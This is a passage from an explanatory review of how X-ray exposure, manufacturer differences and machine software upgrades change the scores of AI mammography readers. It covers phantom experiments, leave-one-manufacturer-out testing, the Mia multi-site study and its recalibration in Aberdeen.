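Five exposures give only a rough estimate of spread. If the scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 9 is compatible with a true value from about 5 to 26. Small differences between settings are also hard to detect. The mean score rose from 42 to 51 when the tube loading was halved from 71 to 36 mAs, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. With a standard deviation of 9 and five exposures at each setting, a direct comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. With 20 exposures, the difference would still have to be at least 8 points, so the thesis does not rule out a modest effect of positioning.

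The phantom is also only 36 mm thick, compared with an average breast thickness of 56 mm among the women screened in south-west London. The team included no calcifications, which noise can hide more easily than a large mass. In a real examination, a cancer visible in both views of the breast has two chances to reach the threshold, because Transpara uses the highest region score. That would raise the 19% in the example to 34% if the two scores varied independently.

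For screening, the most important gap is probably that the experiment did not test a healthy breast. Nearly all screened women are free of cancer, so a centre's recall rate depends mainly on their scores, and the scores for an obvious tumour are a poor guide to those. The experiment also covers only one machine model and one AI system. Alström and colleagues disclose that one of them, Tingberg, has a research grant from Siemens Healthineers, the machine's manufacturer.

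### Evidence from patients and simulations

Kilim, Olar and colleagues (2022) had earlier studied the same question with more varied images in *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*. They collected mammograms from three Hungarian hospitals and took 12 values from each file header, including exposure, dose, compression force and breast thickness. They then trained a neural network on 2,000 images from one hospital to tell whether a woman was under or over 58. They chose age instead of cancer because age is recorded reliably, so disagreements between radiologists could not affect the result.

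The team then reduced the 12 values to two coordinates and measured how far each group of test images lay from the training images. Accuracy fell by up to 10% as the distance grew. It fell even between groups from the same hospital, so the hospital an image came from is a poor guide to its characteristics.

Kilim and colleagues go too far in attributing the loss almost entirely to the physical settings. Two of the hospitals used GE machines and the third used Siemens, so a greater distance often also meant a different detector and different processing. The comparison within one hospital avoids that problem, but breast thickness depends on the woman as well as the machine. A network that estimates age from breast tissue may also respond to exposure quite differently from one that detects tumours.

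Simulation can keep the anatomy fixed. To create the M-SYNTH dataset, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built 1,200 digital breasts and put a mass in half of them (*Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, 2023). They then simulated X-ray images at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the recommended dose. They modelled the machine on the Siemens Inspiration, which the Swedish team also used.

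The paper's abstract and results section differ on how dose affected the neural networks that the team trained on these images. The abstract reports that performance fell as exposure fell, with the best results somewhat below the full dose. The results section reports a minimal effect, with similar AUCs at every dose. The second account seems safer because each test set had only 50 images. If half of them contained a mass, an AUC of 0.90 would have a margin of error of about ±0.09.

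Even if the AI scores did not change with dose, that would not prove that dose does not harm the AI's performance. The team shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, which averages away much of the noise that a lower dose adds, and they included no calcifications.

The FDA group has since released *T-SYNTH* (2025), which pairs synthetic mammograms with tomosynthesis images. A British project starts from real mammograms instead. In *Creation of simulated mammography data to supplement machine learning training datasets*, Worthy, Mackenzie and Smith (2024) describe a way to make a mammogram look as if it came from another detector or was taken at a different dose. They separate the noise into its sources and rescale each one. According to the University of Surrey's *Anna Worthy*, the project alters unprocessed images and then applies image processing, so the results resemble what an AI system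 would normally receive. The main aim is to improve training data, but the method could also simulate the same woman's examination at several doses to measure how much a commercial system's score changes.

Phantom tests can help identify image features that predict cancer better in real women, at least in a simpler kind of model. *Incorporating robustness to imaging physics* sorted numerical image features by how stable they were when the exposure of a phantom changed, then used them to predict which women with apparently clear mammograms would later develop cancer. The most stable quarter of the features predicted better than the least stable quarter, with an AUC of 0.59 compared with 0.54, although neither predicted well.

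### How much exposure could explain

The Swedish regressions give a rough estimate of how much AI scores could differ between two centres with the same machine. At 27 kV with tungsten and rhodium, each extra mAs added 0.035 points to the score (95% confidence interval −0.014 to 0.083). Six of the Siemens Inspirations in the UK survey ran at 150% of the standard dose. Raising the tube loading from 71 to 107 mAs would increase the dose by the same proportion and add about one point to the score, probably no more than three. At 71 mAs, an extra 2 kV would change the score by between −1.7 and +0.8 points.

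These changes are small compared with the adjusted difference of about ten points that *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) found on Philips machines in Swiss patients, although the score scales may not be equivalent. Within the normal clinical range, exposure settings alone probably explain little of the difference between centres that use the same model, at least for an obvious mass. Faint calcifications and unusually low doses could be exceptions.

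Exposure could matter more between machines from different manufacturers. The Swedish experiment did not include the rhodium anode and silver filter that Gennaro and colleagues' GE machine mostly used. But a centre that switches to such a machine also gets a new detector and new processing, so it would be hard to tell how much of any change came from the beam. Processing cannot be ignored, since *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* reports that the AI system's recall rate in Aberdeen roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment.

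## Training on one manufacturer's images and testing on another's

A change of manufacturer alters the beam, the detector and the processing together. Researchers can measure the combined effect by training an AI model on one manufacturer's images and testing it on another's. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues did this in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (2025), using for-presentation images from OPTIMAM, a UK database of mammograms from eight screening sites.

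The task was to classify breast density in women who did not have cancer. Breast density is the proportion of the breast made up of glandular and fibrous tissue rather than fat. Dense tissue can hide tumours, and women with dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer. A commercial program, Volpara, had estimated each woman's density, and the models had to identify the quarter of women with the highest estimates, which were above 9.37%.

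The team trained three models, each on images from 2,169 women: one on Hologic images only, one on GE images only, and one on an equal mix of Hologic, GE and Siemens. There were too few Siemens images to train a Siemens-only model. The separate test sets contained images from 540 women scanned on Hologic machines, 540 on GE and 395 on Siemens.

The model trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images, which is little better than guessing. The model trained on GE images had an AUC of 0.97 on GE images but only 0.68 and 0.63 on the other two manufacturers' images. These are losses of discrimination, so changing the threshold would not fix them.

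The women in the GE test set were not harder to classify, since the GE model did very well on the same set. Luck in training does not seem to explain the fall either. Hickman and colleagues trained five more Hologic models on other women, and their AUCs on the Hologic test set ranged only from 0.974 to 0.982, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The team did not test these five models on GE images, where they might have differed more, but random variation would have to be enormous to explain a fall of 0.42.

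### Why density may be a harder test than cancer

Dense tissue looks light on a mammogram and fat looks dark, so a model can estimate density largely from how much of the breast is light. Image processing changes the brightness across the whole breast. According to *A Review on Automatic Mammographic Density and Parenchymal Segmentation*, this probably distorts the relationship between brightness and the number of X-rays that passed through the breast, and density measurement relies on that relationship.

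Busana, Eng and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of type of full-field digital image on mammographic density assessment*, measured the effect of processing alone by running an automatic density program on raw and processed versions of the same GE exposures from 584 women without cancer. They then ranked the women by density and divided them into fifths. Only 47% of the women fell into the same fifth both times, compared with 20% expected by chance. Results were more consistent when a human reader set the boundary between dense and fatty tissue by eye, with more than 92% of women staying within one fifth of their original place, compared with 64% for the automatic program.

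The effect of image processing on measured breast density also differs between manufacturers. In *Mammographic density assessed on paired raw and processed digital images* (Burton, Byrnes and colleagues, 2016), readers measured 1,294 pairs of raw and processed images. Processing increased the median dense area on Hologic images from 23.6 to 28.2 square centimetres. The increase was similar on GE images, but on Fuji images the difference within pairs was too small to distinguish from zero.

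A tumour can be recognised by its shape and edge as well as its brightness, so changes in grey levels may affect cancer detection less than density classification. *Domain Generalization for Mammographic Image Analysis with Contrastive Learning* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this. The researchers trained networks on GE, United Imaging and Hologic images, then tested them on Siemens images and two public collections. Accuracy at telling dense from non-dense breasts fell from 91.7% to 76.3%. Average precision at finding masses fell only from 88.3% to 83.6%, though this is a different measure. Each test set had just 100 images, so these figures are rough.

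In a larger comparison, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested 15 foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad image collections and then adapt to particular tasks. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model using a single dataset, then tested it on datasets from other countries. The average AUC fell by 0.092 both for density and for predicting radiologists' ratings of suspicion, so the study did not find density especially fragile. For cancer, the average AUC rose slightly, but the datasets define cancer so differently that this result means little. The datasets also differ in much more than their machines, and one consists of scanned films.

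Hickman's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much performance a cancer detector would lose, particularly a commercial one trained on several manufacturers' images. But they show that a model can be almost perfect on one manufacturer's images and nearly useless on another's.

### Leave-one-manufacturer-out testing

Developers usually test a model by dividing their images at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then contain images from the same machines in about the same proportions, so the test measures performance only on machines that supplied training images.

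The overall result can also hide a failure on a rare machine. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 217,672 US mammograms, split without regard to machine, and reported an AUC of 0.945. About 88% of the images came from one model of Hologic machine. Only 399 came from GE's Senographe Pristina, and 19 of those were suspicious or malignant. Missing all 19 would have lowered the model's overall sensitivity by at most 0.3 percentage points compared with detecting them all. Kundu and colleagues sensibly broke their results down by machine, but every machine in such a breakdown may also have contributed training images.

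Leave-one-manufacturer-out testing addresses that problem. With images from four manufacturers, for example, a developer trains on three and tests on the fourth, then repeats the process until each manufacturer has had a turn as the test set. The cost of never having seen manufacturer *m* is

loss(*m*) = AUC of a model trained on all manufacturers − AUC of a model trained on all except *m*

with both AUCs measured on the same test images from *m*. Using the same images means that a difference between the women at different centres cannot pass for an effect of the machine. The two training sets should also be the same size, or some of the loss may simply come from having fewer images.

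Hickman's experiment was a harder test because the team trained two of the models on only one manufacturer's images. Li and colleagues came closer to the full method by training on images from three manufacturers and testing on Siemens images, but they did not repeat the test with each of the other manufacturers held out in turn. Repeating it matters because the result depends on which manufacturer is held out. If Hickman's team had tested the Hologic model only on Siemens images, its AUC of 0.90 would have looked fairly reassuring.

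This method tests a way of training rather than a finished product, because developers normally train the final version on every available image. A screening centre cannot run the test on a commercial system, but it can ask the developer for the results. Even good results would not show whether the system works with new settings on a familiar machine, such as the varied processing set-ups in the UK survey.

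### Training on more varied images

The simplest remedy is to train on images from every manufacturer whose machines the system will be used with. Hickman's mixed model did about as well on Hologic images as the Hologic model. On GE images it did significantly better than the Hologic model but significantly worse than the GE model. Its training set included only a third as many women screened on GE machines as the GE model's did, so a larger share of GE images might have closed the gap. The team estimated a 96% probability that the mixed model was better overall than the GE model and a 75% probability that it was better overall than the Hologic model.

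Training on more mammograms does not necessarily help if they lack variety. DINOv3, one of Nguyen's foundation models, was trained on ordinary images and had an average AUC of 0.677 for cancer on new datasets. Its AUC fell to 0.626 after further training on mammograms from the US collection that Kundu and colleagues used. One manufacturer's images dominate that collection, which may partly explain the drop, although the comparison cannot confirm this.

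When images from other manufacturers are scarce, developers can imitate them. Li and colleagues used a neural network to redraw each mammogram in the styles of the other two manufacturers in the training set, then trained their model to recognise the different versions as the same breast. On the three unseen test sets, accuracy in assessing breast density rose from 76.3% to 84.3%, and average precision for masses rose from 83.6% to 91.3%. Density accuracy hardly changed on images from manufacturers in the training set, where it remained higher than on the unseen sets.

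Restyling one manufacturer's images to look like another's can miss differences that have nothing to do with X-rays. Hurtado, Maia and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the generalization of deep learning models in the segmentation of mammography*, trained a network on GE images to outline the parts of the breast. They scored each outline by its overlap with a human's, where 1 is a perfect match. For dense tissue, the score fell from 0.91 on GE images to 0.65 on 34 Hologic images, and for the nipple it fell from 0.75 to 0.15. The Hologic images had a printed label giving the side and view, which the network could mistake for breast tissue. Redrawing the GE training images in a Hologic style did not solve this problem, but adding fake labels to them helped.

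### Making the images more alike

Harmonisation changes images before the AI system analyses them, so that different manufacturers' images look more alike. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2022) tried a basic version in *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography*, an early study of domain generalisation (making a model work on kinds of data missing from its training set). They trained eight types of mass detector on Hologic images from OPTIMAM and tested them on five other datasets.

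Each detector's score is the area under a curve that plots the share of masses found against the number of false alarms per image, from zero to one. This differs from the AUC in Hickman's experiment, and a score of 0.5 does not mean guessing. The eight detectors scored similarly on Hologic images, the kind they were trained on, with scores between 0.84 and 0.91, but on GE images their scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.71.

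The team standardised the brightness of the images given to the best detector. They learned a typical brightness distribution from the training images, then adjusted the grey levels of each new image to match it. A further version also erased tiny patches of the training images and used a different type of network to extract image features.

| Test images | Original detector | Standardised brightness | All three changes |
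|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic (UK) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Siemens (UK) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| GE (UK) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Philips (UK) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| INbreast (Portugal, Siemens) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| BCDR (Portugal, Siemens) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Standardising the brightness recovered most of the lost performance on GE images, though there were only 83 of them. It made no difference on the BCDR collection, which came from the same model of Siemens machine as INbreast. BCDR had many more benign and very small masses than the training set, and retraining on a fifth of its images raised a similar detector's score from 0.66 to 0.80. The poor performance on BCDR was therefore probably due more to the kind of mass than to the machine. Every image in the study contained a mass, so the results do not show how many false alarms the detectors would raise in healthy women.

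Pan, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, matched the whole brightness distribution instead. For each grey level *p* in an image, they found the share of breast pixels at or below it, C(*p*). They then replaced *p* with the grey level *q* that has the most similar share in a reference:

C_reference(*q*) ≈ C_image(*p*)

A pixel at the 70th percentile of brightness within the breast therefore receives the grey level at the 70th percentile of the reference. The team left out the black background, which would otherwise dominate the calculation.

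Matching could remove real information, because a dense breast should have more light pixels than a fatty one. After matching, a model has to judge density mainly from how the light and dark areas are arranged. Pan and colleagues nevertheless found that matching improved density classification as well as cancer diagnosis. Their 1,824 images came from six manufacturers, but 73% were from IMS and only eight were from GE. They used five-fold cross-validation without holding out any manufacturer, so the gains do not show how well the method would work on a new one.

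Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, trained a small network to choose a tone curve, a rule for making each grey lighter or darker. With brightness *I* running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the network repeatedly applies

*I*ₙ = *I*ₙ₋₁ + αₙ *I*ₙ₋₁(1 − *I*ₙ₋₁)

where it chooses each αₙ between −1 and 1. Black and white stay fixed, while the greys between them move. With α = 0.4, for example, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.6. Because the same curve applies to every pixel, the network cannot draw in or erase a lesion, as a program that redraws the whole image might.

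A density classifier trained on Hologic images had an AUC of only 0.52 on images from an older GE machine when the team used the full range of pixel values. Restricting the values to the display window, the range meant for viewing, raised the AUC to 0.80, and the learned curve raised it to 0.89. Much of the apparent difference between manufacturers therefore came from how the software interpreted the pixel values. Some of the loss in Hickman's experiment could have the same cause, depending on how Hickman's team scaled the images.

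On a third machine, a Clearview, the AUC was 0.90 with or without the curve. The method also needs labelled images from each new machine, and the team used 800 from the GE machine. That makes it more useful for preparing for a known machine than for handling an unexpected one. Another option is to align the AI scores after training, without changing the images.

### Detector or processing?

None of these comparisons can separate the effects of the detector and the processing, because each manufacturer combines its own detectors with its own software. Hickman and colleagues say they do not know which caused the loss. The detector could explain why the Hologic model did much better on Siemens images than on GE images, since Hologic and Siemens use the same detector material and GE uses a different one. But the processing could also explain it, because Hologic's may be more similar to Siemens's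 than to GE's.

Lu and colleagues repaired the fall in density performance by correcting image brightness. A tone curve cannot restore fine detail, so differences in detector resolution probably explain little of that fall. An image's grey levels depend on the X-ray beam and the detector's response as well as on processing. Busana's results show that processing alone can substantially change an automatic density measurement, but they do not show that it caused the losses in Hickman's models.

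Hickman and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with raw ("for-processing") images. If the loss disappeared, the manufacturers' processing would be the likely cause; otherwise, the detector or the beam would be suspected. Because of the storage cost, the English programme does not routinely keep these images. A team with access to the raw files could also process the same exposures with two settings and compare the AI scores. Knowing the cause would matter to centres because a software update can change the processing without changing the detector.

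## An AI reader tested at seven sites and then in Aberdeen

Commercial AI systems are often trained on images from several manufacturers' machines, so a change of machine should affect them less than it affected Hickman's single-manufacturer models. Kheiron Medical Technologies, a London company, trained its mammogram reader, Mia, on images from Hologic, GE, Siemens and IMS Giotto machines. A study at seven sites found that Mia worked well with all four. Researchers in Aberdeen then applied a threshold from that work to images from their own Hologic machines, and found that Mia would have recalled almost half of the women.

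### Seven sites and four manufacturers

In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) ran Mia on 275,900 past screening examinations of 177,882 women. The examinations dated from 2009 to 2019, and none came from women whose data Kheiron had used to develop Mia. An earlier version, *Retrospective large-scale evaluation of an AI system as an independent reader*, appeared as a preprint in 2021. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron, but an outside research organisation wrote the statistical plan and ran the main analysis.

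The study had less variety than "seven sites" suggests. Four of the sites belong to one Hungarian centre, MaMMa Klinika, and the other three are the English centres in Leeds, Nottingham and Lincolnshire. Each of the four centres supplied images only from the manufacturer it used most.

The team kept the natural proportion of cancers, about 1%, instead of adding extra cases. They also included women who had no later screen to confirm that they were free of cancer, a group that many earlier studies left out. Sharma and colleagues argue that excluding these women makes an AI system look better than it is, because their examinations are typically the hardest for it to classify.

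Kheiron had already set the threshold, using other women's images, to balance sensitivity against specificity. The table compares Mia alone with the first human reader over the ten years.

| Centre | Manufacturer | Examinations | Mia's sensitivity | Mia's specificity | First reader's sensitivity | First reader's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Hologic | 64,645 | 79.9% | 89.2% | 81.0% | 95.0% |
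| Nottingham | GE | 69,045 | 76.9% | 89.6% | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Lincolnshire | Siemens | 58,800 | 77.3% | 89.9% | 76.7% | 96.4% |
| MaMMa Klinika | IMS Giotto | 83,410 | 85.7% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 95.4% |

These sensitivities include interval cancers. Among the cancers that screening found, Mia flagged 88.2% and the first reader 90.3%. Mia flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, compared with 26 for the first reader.

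Mia would have recalled between 10.1% and 10.8% of healthy women at each of the three English centres, although each centre used a different manufacturer's machines. The images looked different. Of the four manufacturers, Hologic's processing emphasised sharp features the most and Siemens's the least. Differences between the women are unlikely to have cancelled out an effect of the machine at all three centres, though this could in principle happen at one. The results were also steady over time, with Mia's specificity at each centre in 2015 within about one percentage point of its ten-year average.

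The paper refers to Mia's "pre-defined decision thresholds" in the plural, so Kheiron may have set a separate threshold for each manufacturer. If it did, this consistency would show that calibrating for each manufacturer works, rather than that Mia gives similar scores to all four kinds of image.

### Manufacturer or country?

Mia's specificity was much higher in Hungary, where it would have recalled only 3.9% of healthy women. All the Hungarian images, and no others, came from IMS Giotto machines, so the study cannot separate the effect of the manufacturer from that of the country. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the region.

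Part of the gap in sensitivity arises because the team counted interval cancers over two years in Hungary and three in England, matching each country's screening interval. This gave 1.0 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations in Hungary and 1.5 in England, so the Hungarian calculation included fewer of the cancers that are hardest to detect.

This does not explain the difference in specificity. Human readers also didn't seem to find healthy Hungarian women easier to clear, since the first reader's specificity in Hungary was within the English range. The mammography machines therefore remain a possible cause. But if the Giotto images had simply lowered every score, Mia should have caught fewer cancers in Hungary, and it caught more.

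### Why simulated double reading can conceal a bad threshold

The study's main results are for Mia replacing the second reader. The team compared each first reader's past opinion with Mia's. If the two agreed, that opinion became the decision. If they disagreed, the team used the arbitrator's past decision or, if there had been no arbitration, the second reader's.

They then tested whether this arrangement was "non-inferior" to two human readers, meaning no more than 10% worse in relative terms. For example, they divided the sensitivity with Mia by the sensitivity without it, and the whole 95% confidence interval of that ratio had to be above 0.9. The arrangement passed at every centre for recall rate, cancer detection rate, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value.

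| Centre | Recall rate, two readers | Recall rate, reader and Mia | Cancers per 1,000, two readers | Cancers per 1,000, reader and Mia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 5.1% | 5.1% | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Nottingham | 2.8% | 2.8% | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Lincolnshire | 3.6% | 3.6% | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| MaMMa Klinika | 9.2% | 7.8% | 7.7 | 7.6 |

Sensitivity at Leeds fell from 87.1% to 84.8%, a small loss that still counted as non-inferior. The ratio was 0.97, with a confidence interval of 0.96 to 0.99, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Sharma and colleagues expect better results in live use, because a cancer that Mia flagged but the readers missed can appear in old records as a false alarm.

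These tests could hardly have exposed a wrong threshold. When Mia recommended recalling a woman and the first reader did not, the simulation used what had actually happened to her. An AI system that recalled everyone would therefore have missed none of the cancers that screening had found. The only extra recalls would have been women whom the first reader wanted to recall but colleagues had cleared. A system that recalled nobody would still have kept the 2,086 of 2,310 screen-detected cancers (90.3%) that the first reader had flagged, which is close to the limit for passing.

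The same rule limited the benefit of Mia's better detection of interval cancers. Of the 111 that Mia flagged, the simulated double reading caught only 27, because most of the human readers had not recalled those women.

A threshold failure would show up in Mia's own specificity and in the arbitration rate, the share of examinations on which the two readers disagree. With Mia as second reader, that rate rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. The team estimated that human readers would still have 30% less work if an arbitration takes four times as long as an ordinary reading, and 45% less if it takes the same time.

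### The same AI system in Aberdeen

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023), Clarisse de Vries and colleagues tested Mia on 55,916 examinations from NHS Grampian, the health board that covers Aberdeen. The examinations dated from April 2016 to March 2019, and screening had found cancer in 450 of them. All the images came from five machines of the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and all five met the health service's quality standards.

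Both studies used version 2.0.1 of Mia, which the journal article on the seven sites shortens to 2.0, so an update to Mia cannot explain the difference in results. Kheiron ran Mia without access to the women's diagnoses, and university researchers analysed the scores in a secure system that the company could not enter.

Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. These scores ranked the women very well, with an AUC of 0.95. The team first used Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, for which they cited the seven-site preprint. At that threshold, Mia flagged 97.3% of the cancers but would have recalled 26,671 women, or 47.7%, compared with 5.0% for the human readers. Only 1.6% of the women Mia would have recalled had a cancer that screening found.

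Mia would have recalled 47.3% of the women without such a cancer, compared with 10.8% of healthy women in Leeds, which also used Hologic machines. The two studies define healthy women slightly differently, but that could explain only a little of the gap. If healthy women's scores are normally distributed, they would have to shift by about 1.2 standard deviations to produce this gap, more than twice the half-point shift in the made-up example, where the AUC did not change either.

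Differences between the women are an unlikely explanation. The Aberdeen women were about the same age as the English women, and screening in Aberdeen found 8.0 cancers per 1,000, close to the English rates.

As a second reader, Mia would have recalled few of these women on its own, but it would have sent many examinations to arbitration. If it had disagreed with the first reader on 45% of examinations, and each arbitration had taken as long as an ordinary reading, human readers would have had 29% less work by the method Sharma's team used. If each arbitration had taken four times as long, they would have had 31% more.

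### A jump at each machine's software upgrade

To find a better threshold, the team gave Kheiron 16,204 examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer. The company chose the threshold *p* that minimises

|TPR(*p*) − 1 + FPR(*p*)|

TPR, the true positive rate, is the sensitivity, and FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 minus the specificity. The formula therefore gives the threshold at which sensitivity and specificity are equal, which was 0.2938.

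The team then plotted the share of women that Mia would have recalled each month on each machine. The rate jumped on four of the five machines, at different times. The image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% with version 1.7 and from 23.8% to 38.6% with version 1.8.

The timing makes the upgrade a convincing cause. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* estimates that one machine switched from software version 1.7 to 1.8 in September 2016 and three others switched in February, March and May 2019, as the team had some images from after the main study period. The fifth machine, in a mobile unit, kept version 1.7. For more than two years, then, one machine ran version 1.8 while the other four ran version 1.7, in the same screening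 service and with the same version of Mia. A gradual change in the women screened or in how radiographers worked would not have produced separate jumps on those dates.

The jumps also show that software alone can substantially shift an AI system's scores, which helps with the question about detectors and processing that Hickman's experiment left open. The upgrade included several changes that might affect the images, and the study does not identify which one shifted the scores.

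Human readers' performance changed little. The first reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it. Sensitivity went from 85.4% to 87.9%, and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%. The later sensitivity is imprecise because it is based on only 66 cancers. The specificity is based on more than 10,000 examinations, enough to reveal a change close to the size of Mia's.

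### Two thresholds for one machine model

No single threshold suited both software versions, so Kheiron set one at 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and another at 0.4319 for images from after it. Both are far above the preset 0.1117, so the Aberdeen images scored much higher than the preset was designed for even with the old software, and the upgrade raised the scores further.

The second threshold was harder to set because there were fewer cancers. Even after the team supplied 35 more from the machine that had switched first, there were 97, compared with 118 for the old software. The team also had to relax its definition of a healthy woman. For the old software, a woman counted as healthy only if she had a clear screen three years later, but too few women had had one since the upgrade.

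The team tested the new thresholds on the 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used for calibration. These included 303 cancers found by screening.

| Reader | Women recalled | Recall rate | Specificity | Cancers flagged, of 303 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 | 48.3% | 52.1% | 298 |
| Mia, two new thresholds | 5,896 | 13.0% | 87.6% | 277 |
| First human reader | 2,446 | 5.4% | 95.2% | 261 |

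The new thresholds cut recalls by 16,033 and flagged cancers by 21, which is about 760 fewer recalls for each cancer no longer flagged. Mia still flagged more cancers than the first reader, though chance could explain that difference (p = 0.067).

Mia's recall rate remained high partly because of how Kheiron chose the thresholds. Kheiron's formula gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity. When fewer than 1% of women have cancer, a specificity of 87.6% means recalling about one woman in eight. The UK standard is a recall rate below 9%, but that applies to the final decision after double reading and arbitration. The team concluded that Mia would work best alongside human readers, as Kheiron also recommends.

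With the new thresholds, Mia performed about as well as it had at the English centres, so most of the problem seems to have been a threshold failure. Some loss of discrimination after the upgrade is harder to rule out. The machine that switched in 2016 supplied most of the examinations with the new software. On that machine, Mia's specificity was 87.3%, in line with the others. Its sensitivity was 83.9%, the lowest of the five machines, but this estimate is based on only 31 cancers, with a confidence interval of 66% to 95%.

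Small differences also remained between machines of the same model. Mia's recall rate ranged from 11.9% on one machine to 15.5% on the mobile unit, a wider range than chance would explain. The study does not show whether this was due to differences between the machines or between the women screened on them.

Mia also flagged 47 of the 138 interval cancers in the test set. That overstates the benefit, because a system that recalls 13% of women would flag about 18 by chance. Reviewers saw no lesion on the earlier mammograms in 15 of the 47 cases. More encouragingly, Mia flagged all three cancers that reviewers judged clearly visible on the earlier images.

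### Why the seven sites gave no warning

Kheiron had calibrated Mia on images from an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions, which Aberdeen used. The 64,645 Hologic examinations from Leeds must therefore have come from other models, so they could not show how Mia would score Aberdeen's images. The Selenia Dimensions was common in the UK, where the later survey found 128 of them running seven versions of the software.

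The size of the seven-site study did not help show how the AI reader would perform on machine models or software versions missing from it, because more examinations from the same machines only make the results for those machines more precise. The four Hungarian sites added little variety in equipment because all their images came from one manufacturer.

Averages can also hide the effect of an upgrade at a site in the study. Suppose a centre has five equally busy machines and an AI system recalls 10% of women on each. If an upgrade triples the rate on one machine, the centre's average rises only to 14%. The Aberdeen team saw the jumps because they plotted monthly results for each machine, while Sharma and colleagues present averages for each centre over one or ten years.

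It is also unclear how well the Aberdeen thresholds would work at other sites, so the team called for independent tests at another centre with the same machine model and software version.

### GEMINI: Mia in live use

The next study, GEMINI, took place in the same health board and used Mia during routine screening from February to October 2023 (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Both Mia, now at version 3, and the software on the Selenia Dimensions machines, now at version 1.10, had changed since the earlier study.

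Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before the study began, but there was too little time, and data governance rules made it impractical. The team instead used thresholds based on the earlier Aberdeen data. They also paused all changes to the machines' hardware and software during the study because they knew an upgrade could affect Mia's results.

The old data were a good enough guide to how often Mia would flag women. At the main threshold, it flagged 14.6%, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the increase could be natural variation or an effect of the newer machine software. The updates to Mia and to the machines might have had opposite effects, so the similar rates do not show that the scores were stable. Because the equipment was kept unchanged during GEMINI, the study could not test how Mia would perform after another upgrade.

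The study's design limited the harm a bad threshold could do. Two people read every examination as usual, without seeing Mia's result. If they cleared a woman whom Mia had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her images with the suspicious areas outlined.

This happened for 1,345 of the 10,889 women. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Seven of these cancers were invasive, and four were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra review increased the total by 10.4%, or about one more cancer for every 1,000 women.

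If Mia had flagged 47.7% of the women, as it did with the preset threshold, the senior readers would have had about 5,000 extra reviews to do. When Mia is used this way, a threshold that is too low mainly adds to staff workload, but one that is too high would be harder to notice because Mia would send fewer women for review and find fewer extra cancers.

Most of the reviews (63%) took 30 seconds or less. In just over half of the cases they dismissed, the senior readers did so because the suspicious area had not changed since an earlier mammogram. Mia does not use earlier mammograms, so some of its false alarms cannot be removed by changing the threshold without also losing cancers.

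The workload was somewhat heavier than planned. The evaluation plan, in the supplement to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, projected that the extra review would cover about a tenth of women and lead to about 38 recalls.

It is hard to say how many of the 11 cancers were found because of Mia. Senior readers might have found some of them in any second look at the same examinations, and the study had no comparison group that received an extra review without AI. However, four of the 11 women had already been cleared at arbitration. Results for interval cancers were not yet available.

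The team also used the scores to simulate other workflows. The main one combined the extra review with letting Mia replace the second reader whenever Mia and the first reader both cleared a woman. This would have kept the 10.4% increase in cancers detected and reduced the number of human readings by up to 31%. The recall rate would have changed little (−0.8% relative, 90% confidence interval −4.4% to +2.9%). Replacing the second reader used a lower threshold than the extra review, and a shift in scores would affect both. The simulations also assume that people would read the same way if they had less work and knew that Mia was the other reader.

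These results apply only to women whose images Mia could read. Of the 17,421 women who attended, 4,992 were left out because an IT fault stopped their images from reaching Mia. This probably did not distort the results, since these women had recall and cancer detection rates similar to the rest. Mia rejected another 1,260 examinations, about one in ten of those it received, as outside its intended use.

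A larger trial was due to start in autumn 2025, according to the University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?*. It will test several AI systems on 660,000 women across the UK. Kheiron now belongs to DeepHealth.

### The data needed to recalibrate

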